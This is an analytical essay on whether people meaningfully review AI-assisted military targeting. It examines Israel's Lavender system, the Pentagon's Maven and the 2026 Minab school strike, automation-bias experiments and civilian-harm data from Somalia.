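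The Ministry of Defence's rules for AI call for "appropriate human oversight". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares this wording with the American version and with NATO's, which asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The three standards differ in what people must exercise, but none defines "appropriate". The Cove also offers draft procedures for individual units, which is probably the level at which the word has to be defined.

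*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control under the British plans and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. The two problems are connected, because a force that doesn't find out whom its strikes killed can't tell whether its approvers are catching mistakes. For years, the ministry acknowledged killing only one civilian with the thousands of munitions it had used against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

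### The dispute over 20 seconds

On paper, Israel's procedure requires a target suggested by Habsora to pass through an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander before a strike, and analysts must examine every target independently.

B., the senior officer who told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, described a much less thorough review. Each day he reviewed dozens of the names that Lavender had marked. He mainly checked that the target was male, since Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad do not recruit women. He said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval", in testimony quoted by Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace.

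This check could reveal that a phone now belonged to a woman, but not that a male target was a nurse, a cousin with the same name or someone who had left Hamas years earlier.

Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in less than three eight-hour days. At an hour per name, they would need more than 460 days. If a commander wants the whole list checked within a week, that deadline largely determines how carefully his officers can check each name.

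The army denies that Lavender is a list of people approved for attack, and some researchers doubt the 20-second account. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". Citing the Washington Post's later investigation, they conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

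The Post's sources said that the wartime rules still required one piece of intelligence from a human source, so a score alone was not enough. But this requirement doesn't show how long anyone spent reading a file, since an officer can confirm in 20 seconds that it includes one informant's report. Some troops reportedly ignored the rule altogether, which makes hasty reviews more plausible.

The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of his own work, and other officers may have taken longer. It also leaves out the later steps, in which somebody had to locate the man, estimate civilian deaths and assign a bomb. According to the officers, though, those steps didn't reopen the question of whether he was a fighter. The evidence therefore suggests that some reviews took seconds, but it doesn't show how many reviews were that short.

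Kahn and her co-authors are right that commanders made important choices before B. opened a file. People chose the score that put a man on the list and how much corroboration his case needed. But they made those choices without looking at the individual man, and B. barely looked at him either.

### A thousand decisions an hour

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose 20-person targeting cell made Maven famous, set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Emelia Probasco, who studied the corps, wrote in 2024 that these decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them. The corps could therefore meet its goal with fewer than 1,000 strikes an hour.

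Vision of Humanity suggests that Cooper's remark about seconds seems to confirm that US forces reached this rate in Iran, but he was describing how quickly a process runs, not how many decisions his staff made in an hour. The published strike figures are also much lower. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI to attack 2,000 targets in 96 hours, Task & Purpose reports. This is about 21 an hour, or one every 173 seconds. Staff would have made more decisions than this if they also rejected many targets, but the declaration, as reported, covers only the targets attacked.

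A thousand decisions an hour means one every 3.6 seconds for the unit as a whole. The time available for each review also depends on how many people share the work and how many must agree:

seconds per review = 3,600 × reviewers ÷ (decisions per hour × reviews per decision)

| Reviewers | Reviews per decision | Time for each review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.6 seconds |
| 20 | 1 | 72 seconds |
| 20 | 2 | 36 seconds |
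| 167 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 334 | 2 | 10 minutes |

Even 72 seconds is an overestimate for a cell of 20, because it assumes that everyone reviews targets without a break. In practice, some would be gathering information or talking to aircrews.

Requiring two people to agree on each strike halves the time for each review if the number of staff stays the same. Suppose a reviewer with 72 seconds misses 20% of wrongly chosen targets. If two reviewers have 36 seconds each and make independent mistakes, a wrong target gets through only when both miss it. The second reviewer then helps as long as each of them misses less than about 45%, since 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 0.20. But if both look at the same misleading file, they will tend to make the same mistakes. In the worst case, the second reviewer catches nothing the first one missed, and both miss more because they have less time.

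Reviewers don't have to divide their time equally. If 20 people have an hour each to review 1,000 cases, and they spend 20 seconds on each of 900 easy ones, they have nine minutes for each of the remaining 100. This is sensible if somebody can recognise the difficult cases. A tank in an open field may need only a few seconds. But if the targeting software also labels cases as easy, its mistakes in those cases will get the least attention.

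Strikes can come quickly even when people have taken a long time to review the targets. On the first day of the Iran war, US forces struck a target about every 86 seconds, but intelligence staff had begun listing Iranian targets years before, so people may have examined many of them at length. However, an approval based on an early review can go out of date. The girls' school in Minab shared a compound with a Revolutionary Guard base until the two were separated in 2016. According to Vision of Humanity, The New York Times reported that investigators blamed old intelligence for the strike on the school in their early findings. If the approver had only that old intelligence, more time to review it would not have helped.

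### People in two stages out of six

Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, and the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, claim that in some operations people remain in only two of the six stages of the kill chain. Their joint work includes a visual project, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, which presents militaries as handing life-and-death decisions to flawed technology. The kill chain they analyse is a fictitious reconstruction. It can show how a force might combine existing tools, but it isn't evidence that any particular strike happened this way, or of how common such operations are.

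The number of stages that involve people would be a poor measure of human control, even in a real operation. Suppose that, in the six steps of American dynamic targeting, software finds, fixes and tracks a truck and later assesses the damage, while people handle only "target" and "engage". Those people may still check what the truck is carrying, judge the risk to bystanders, choose the weapon and call off the attack. In another force, a person might press a key at all six steps without questioning what the software found.

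The claim describes a real weakness if the people who remain all come late in the process. A commander at the fourth step has to rely on the results of the first three. Unless the commander can ask someone to identify the truck again, the only choice left is whether to attack what is on the screen.

### What makes approval a decision

The time an approver needs to check a target depends on the target. The path of a missile heading for a ship may identify it as a threat almost at once, but finding out whether a man in an apartment is a fighter can take days. Forces could set a minimum review time by measuring how long trained reviewers need to find typical mistakes, then limit how many targets they send to each approver.

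The approver also needs information that doesn't depend on the source of the recommendation. If software has marked a man because of his phone calls, the approver learns little about whether he is a fighter by listening to his voice on the same phone. A recent photograph or an informant who knows him could reveal a mistake, as long as the software hadn't already used the informant's report to score him.

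A person has the authority to refuse a strike if their refusal stops it. By this standard, vetting by US intelligence agencies is advice rather than approval, because the commander can overrule it. A supervisor "on the loop" may have full authority to stop a weapon but be unable to do so before it hits.

Finally, refusing must not bring a penalty. B. described constant pressure to supply more targets, which makes every rejected name a problem for the officer who rejects it. In Ukraine, a crew that decides not to kill an infantryman gives up points that its unit could spend on drones. Smaller burdens can matter too. If approving a target takes one click and refusing it takes a written explanation, a tired officer has a reason to approve it.

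A force can test whether the officers who approve strikes are making real decisions. Counting refusals isn't enough, because a low number could mean either that the targets are good or that officers aren't checking them. Airport security services face the same problem, so they insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Armed forces could similarly plant targets they know to be wrong and block any attack on them. If officers approve the planted targets as readily as the real ones, their approval is nominal, even if they had the time and authority to refuse.

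## Do people correct the machine when it is wrong?

An officer may have enough time, good information and full authority to refuse a strike, and still approve it because the software recommended it. This automation bias can also make people fail to act when the machine gives no alert. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Either fault can kill civilians, since an officer may accept a false report that a clinic is a drone workshop or ignore a correct warning that a suspected workshop is a clinic.

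### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn and colleagues, who doubt the account of 20-second reviews in Gaza, ran what they describe as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet played ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds they could still see enough to work out the answer, but in the harder ones a feature could be completely hidden.

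In most rounds, the cadets then received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the teammate as extensively tested or still in testing.

They compared the cadets with 702 people from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Like the cadets, these 702 had attended university and were about 22 on average. The main results cover the easier rounds in which the advice came from the AI.

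| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Model's estimate for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The first two pairs of percentages measure the same mistake as a share of different totals. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those in which the advice was right. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that covers only rounds with wrong advice. These rates are about twice as high because about half of the advice was wrong. They are the ones that matter to someone whom software has wrongly marked as a target. The cadets followed about one wrong recommendation in 12, and the public followed more than one in six.

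Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. The data probably don't support this, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. About half of the advice was right, so the 45% of all rounds counted as aversion is about 90% of the rounds with correct advice. In many of those rounds, people had probably given the right answer already and had no reason to change it.

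In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which allows a rough correction. If first answers in the real rounds were equally accurate, cadets who started with a wrong answer rejected correct advice about half the time, and members of the public who started with one rejected it about 80% of the time. The same correction raises the figures for automation bias, because wrong advice can only mislead someone who starts with the right answer. By this estimate, wrong advice changed about 10% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's. The practice rounds had no time limit, so the true figures may differ considerably, but the cadets were probably better than the public at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

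It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may have helped. The cadets did know more about AI and were more sceptical of its accuracy. But in the statistical model, being a cadet predicted who would follow wrong advice, while knowledge of AI and attitudes to it did not. Other differences between the groups could explain the result. West Point selects its students, and the comparison group came from nine countries, including Japan and Russia. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot.

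Cadets changed their answers about as often when the advice came from a human analyst as when it came from an AI, so some apparent automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague.

The cadets were also students taking a survey for a little course credit, and they took a median of 12 minutes to finish it. Their mistakes could not kill anyone, and they did not have to approve hundreds of targets during a night shift.

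### Advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which people followed bad advice far more often. The first tested 135 people in a laboratory, and the second tested 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, after a reminder that a mistake could kill children.

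The robot's opinions were random, and it had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed, they still reversed their answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% initially to 53.8% after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

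The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A physically present robot with a human shape had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. In the second experiment, people reversed their answers 65.1% of the time even with a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box.

When the robot agreed with participants, they almost never changed their minds, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement carried no information. An officer who half suspects that a target is a fighter and then sees a high score may become more confident in the same way.

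The contrast with the cadets is smaller than the figures of 67% and 8% suggest. Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed, and they counted every reversal, including changes from a wrong answer to the right one. The most comparable figures from the aircraft task are the rough estimates of 10% for cadets and 35% for the public. The rest of the difference is probably because people could check their answers more easily in the aircraft task. They could identify the aircraft from its wings and tail, and in the easier rounds they could compare these with a guide. In the drone task, the symbol had disappeared and people had only an uncertain memory of it.

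Horowitz and Kahn found a similar pattern in their full sample of 9,000 people. More of them changed their answers in the harder rounds. Those who had correctly identified every practice aircraft changed their answer on an AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had identified none.

The predicted chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge are overconfident about what AI can do. But the AI was right about half the time, so these figures measure how often people followed its advice, not how often it misled them. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports that people with a positive view of AI may be more easily misled by it.

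A machine's advice may make little difference when the scene is clear. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues put people in simulated battles and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Only some participants saw labels from object-recognition software. In simple situations, where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels had no significant effect on their choices. An Australian Army Research Centre article about this kind of research adds that people may sometimes give a machine's data no weight.

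These experiments suggest that people rely on a machine most when they can't judge for themselves. This is a concern with software such as Lavender, because an officer can't tell from a phone record whether a man is a fighter, whereas a soldier can see that a truck isn't a tank.

### A test with Israeli military personnel

The best evidence against this pessimistic conclusion comes from Israel, where the fear of rubber-stamping is greatest. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

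Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was greatest when many civilians were likely to die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations, but objects that legal scholars have repeatedly assumed such a bias without testing for it.

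The result is important because the participants were military personnel and the decisions resembled real ones. It shows that they trusted software less than people, but not that they could recognise the software's mistakes. An officer might approve 60% of the strikes that software recommends and 70% of those that analysts recommend, and still be unable to tell good recommendations from bad ones in either group.

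It also doesn't refute B.'s account of 20-second reviews, because a person who distrusts software in an experiment may still follow an order to accept its output. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction. If commanders write standing procedures instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, they argue, the commanders are at fault. Training the staff to be more sceptical would then do little good.

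### When the software gives no alert

None of these experiments shows how often people miss something because the machine didn't mention it. In the aircraft task, a round without advice ended as soon as the cadet answered, so the researchers couldn't test this form of automation bias.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer that alerted them to most events but occasionally failed to. These students missed 41% of the events the computer didn't report, while students without a computer missed 3% of the same events. All the instruments were working and in view, but the students with the computer had stopped watching them closely.

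People who approve targets may not have the information they need to notice the machine's mistakes. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one, from software that removes options before the commander sees them. If a program shows five buildings and leaves out a sixth, which is the real command post, even a sceptical officer can't choose it. Training people to question recommendations doesn't solve this problem.

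### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two air-defence disasters show both dangers outside the laboratory. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an automated error and continued because units normally relied on the automatic settings.

On March 23, a Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They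 also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have corrected its classification as the Tornado's path changed.

On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after its system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the crew did not yet mean to approve an attack when an officer ordered the launchers made ready, but the battery fired at once because it was in auto-fire mode.

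As with target lists, false alarms were likely because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. On July 3, 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but sailors told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one had linked it to a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. He fired two missiles, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

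Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. The Navy's investigation suggests instead that the crew misread information to fit their expectation of an attack, which they held partly because Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship the year before. The display made misreading easier because it gave the aircraft's altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling. There is little sign that anyone saw the correct data and chose not to believe it.

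Still, a simple instruction to trust the machine more or less would not suit both cases, because greater trust in the data might have saved the airliner, while less might have saved the Tornado. Both crews needed a way to check a particular claim in the minute or so they had.

### Why a more accurate machine can be harder to correct

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who often catch a machine making mistakes keep checking it, but to someone who has found nothing wrong in 500 recommendations, checking the next one seems like a waste of time.

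Better software can lead to more wrong strikes if reviewers become less attentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software is wrong about ten targets in every hundred and reviewers catch six of those mistakes, so four get through. Its developers then halve the error rate to five in a hundred, but the reviewers relax and catch only one mistake in ten. On average, 4.5 mistakes now get through. This requires a steep fall in attention. If reviewers still caught three mistakes in ten, only 3.5 would get through and the change would be worthwhile. In both cases, though, reviewers add less protection than before, and the force may not notice because its software has improved and its officers still sign every approval.

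People also miss rare things when no machine is advising them. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. An officer looking for the one wrong name in a hundred has a similar task, but can't recognise a wrong name by sight as the volunteers could recognise a tool.

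### Which remedies have evidence behind them

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) proposes better training, design and procedures as remedies. The evidence for particular measures is uneven, and most of it comes from outside the armed forces.

One safeguard is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In 2024 Ujué Agudo and colleagues reported experiments in which volunteers judged defendants in invented criminal cases. Wrong advice from an AI reduced their accuracy more when it came before their own verdict than after. But judging first isn't enough. The cadets and the participants in the drone experiments all did so, and the drone participants still abandoned most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

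Armed forces would also find it hard to arrange blind judgements for target lists. An officer usually receives a file because software or an analyst has already marked the person in it, so the officer knows the recommendation before opening the file. A blind judgement would require mixing in files on people whom nobody had marked.

Independent checking has better support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it for themselves. A second person isn't necessarily an independent check. When Mosier, Skitka and other researchers tested professional pilots in a simulator in 2001, crews of two, who had the same display, made about as many automation errors as pilots flying alone. Accountability worked better in a 2000 study by Skitka and her colleagues, where participants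 who were told they would have to account for their accuracy checked the machine's information more often and made fewer mistakes.

Explaining the machine's recommendations is a more doubtful remedy. According to the abstract of the Israeli study, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. But people who see a convincing explanation may approve more strikes, which is an improvement only if the recommendations are right. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of two kinds of decision support in industry, cites earlier experiments that link more elaborate explanations to stronger over-reliance. An explanation is most useful when it gives the officer something to check, such as the date of the photograph or the name on the phone contract.

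Telling people how reliable the machine is can also help them decide when to trust it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a teammate described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the comparison group made almost no distinction. That was sensible, but in the experiment both teammates were wrong equally often. A false or outdated label would therefore mislead the most careful officers more than others. Lavender's 90% accuracy figure may have become outdated once the army lowered the cut-off.

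An officer who knows only the average error rate also can't tell which recommendations to doubt. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a more specific warning with 30 pilots, who used an aid that diagnosed ice on a simulated aircraft. Half of them saw only the aid's overall reliability, and the others also saw its current level of confidence. The second group stalled less often and was quicker to abandon bad advice. Targeting software could display its confidence too, but this would help only if that confidence fell when the software was likely to be wrong. Software trained on how people use their phones in peacetime might still report high confidence after a war had changed those habits.

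Training seems to work best when it includes the machine's failures. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested engineering students who used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it might. But checking more didn't reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. Some looked at the right information and still didn't register that it contradicted the machine.

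In experiments that Wolfe's group published in 2007, volunteers missed fewer rare targets after searching short runs of pictures in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they were right. Similar practice might also help approvers catch rare errors. At the start of each shift, a force could give them a batch of old files, many of them wrong, and tell them immediately which mistakes they had missed. It would need files for which it knows the truth, so it would have to investigate whom its earlier strikes had killed.

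## Has AI targeting reduced mistakes or added to them?

Supporters of AI targeting expect it to spare civilians because software can detect things that overworked analysts miss, while critics think more civilians will die because it helps forces strike faster than anyone can check. Both sides have cited the missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on the country.

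### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school taught boys and girls in a building that had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base beside it. Some pupils were children of officers at the base and others came from the town, according to a reconstruction by the news agency AP. When bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, staff started phoning parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike on Minab came at around 10:45, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed while pupils were still waiting for their parents.

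Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out, so nobody has a complete list of the dead. The most careful count comes from Airwars, which spent months checking names against public sources. AP reports that the group identified 157 people killed: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of them school staff. Airwars estimates that 157 to 168 people died and another 95 to 111 were injured. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

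Other figures are higher. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175 deaths in March, and Klare gives more than 170. According to AP, Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says they reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. That would be 45 more dead children than Airwars could name, so somebody may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

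### How the school stayed on the target list

The base had been in American intelligence databases for years. Defense One reports that, according to the Pentagon's preliminary findings, the school building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). A US official told AP that the people preparing targets didn't know the building was a school.

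The no-strike list should have protected it. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the list was well known to be out of date. The centre was updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut staff there and the work stopped. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's wider programme for reducing civilian harm. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one.

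Officials told Allam that the old policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. It is less certain that they would have saved this school, because the mistake had gone uncorrected since at least 2019, including about two years when the centre existed and still had its staff.

CNN reported that the databases also gave a general warning that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed such warnings in their hurry to supply targets for the start of the war. Cohen's sources say this contributed directly to the strike.

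Defense One argues that the strike shows Maven moving targets along faster than people can validate them. The rush before the war fits that argument, but the site had been on file for years, and a final check would have been feasible. In the two days before the war, 21 analysts working 12-hour shifts could between them have spent half an hour on each of the thousand or so targets that US forces struck on the first day, probably long enough to look at a recent satellite photograph.

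### Did people or software cause the mistake?

In March, officials mostly blamed people and told the New York Times that AI was an unlikely cause. According to Gizmodo's summary of the newspaper's report, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed that information to Central Command.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article by Albergotti (2026) for the news site Semafor, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said analysts had missed the new walls and separate entrance in satellite images. They said analysts had also either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can compare far more images and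 documents than people can. The military already had software for comparing old and new satellite photographs, but reviewers normally requested a comparison only when something about a site looked wrong.

Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, attributes the strike on the Iranian school to flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline of a newsletter article summarising the investigation, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), goes further than those findings. The overreliance was that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence about a target. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

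The two accounts are compatible. People put the wrong information in the database and failed to correct it, as Semafor's sources said. Other people then seem to have assumed the file was correct because Maven hadn't flagged a problem. The students in Skitka's flight simulator similarly stopped watching their instruments because the computer raised no alarm. Software can therefore contribute to a mistaken strike without producing a false statement, if people believe it performs a check that it doesn't.

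EconoTimes writes that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. That would give Maven a larger role, and if it had picked out the site by itself, Semafor's sources would be wrong about where the error began. It seems more likely that Maven retrieved a site already in the database and presented it to a planner, though only the Pentagon's records could confirm this. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but we can't tell from this what that person had checked.

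### The unpublished inquiry and the changes to Maven

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. Analysts would normally then review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence in a third stage, but by early July nobody had ordered that review. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced it, while another source said both could have gone ahead. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which usually does this work, also had reason to be cautious, because its previous director had lost his job after a third-stage review contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities.

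The independent investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April. An official said the command needed more time because the failures went back years. AP notes that the Pentagon, by comparison, took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

The Pentagon hadn't published the Minab inquiry by October 23, and no public version appears to have come out since. Trump has said he doesn't think the United States carried out the attack. Admiral Cooper has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American strike. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (see also Jagran, 2026).

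Central Command has made dozens of changes to the Maven software anyway, working with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. The command has also added more public information to the process and strengthened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

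These changes address the right problem, but Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If Maven flags a school and nobody updates the database, the warning will stay in one system while other staff work from another, as happened with the analyst's note in 2019. Commanders could also bypass Maven's warnings, as they bypassed the earlier ones.

The new check might make people less careful with the files it doesn't flag. Imagine 100 target files with serious errors, of which reviewers would find 30 without help, letting 70 through. If reviewers stop examining the files Maven doesn't flag, 20 errors get through when Maven flags 80, but 75 get through when it flags only 25. To tell whether the new system is safer, Central Command would need to know how many errors reviewers find without help and how many Maven flags, and it has published neither figure.

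### How well Maven recognises objects

The usual figures for Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In that data, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times repeated these figures in March 2026, and there seems to be no newer public comparison. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the software that US forces used in Iran.

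Earlier versions of Project Maven were less accurate. More than half of the program's early detections were wrong, according to Kraus's review (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, of journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). The first models' accuracy was below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions.

At a recognition rate of 60%, the software missed or misidentified 40% of the objects in the test. Missing a tank may get soldiers killed, but it doesn't put a civilian on a target list. Outsiders can't estimate the danger to civilians from this rate unless the Pentagon also publishes how often Maven marks civilian objects as military ones, such as a tractor as a tank.

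Even if analysts score 84% on their own, they might do better with Maven. If they miss 16% of tanks and the software misses 40%, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same tank only about 6% of the time, so together they would find about 94%. They would also produce both sets of false alarms, unless the analysts examined each detection and rejected the bad ones. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions.

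Camouflage can also hide enemies from targeting software. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets for this reason.

### A correct detection near Barisha

Software can detect an object correctly and still help to kill civilians. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to Shabibi (2026) in *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation that draws on Manson's book.

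A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press when helicopters fired on them. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

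If this account is correct, the detector correctly identified a vehicle. Somebody then had to judge, with little time during a raid, whether the people inside were a threat. A better detector would not have corrected that judgement, but it might have brought more vehicles to the commander's attention, some carrying fighters and others carrying farm workers.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached the US special forces base at Baledogle, Somalia, in December 2017. Shabibi's investigation compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The Intercept worked on the investigation with Airwars and also published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures in the first three rows below.

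| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, about 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher average number of deaths per strike.

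The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians is weak. The two rates are one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) and one in five (about 31 of 153). If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

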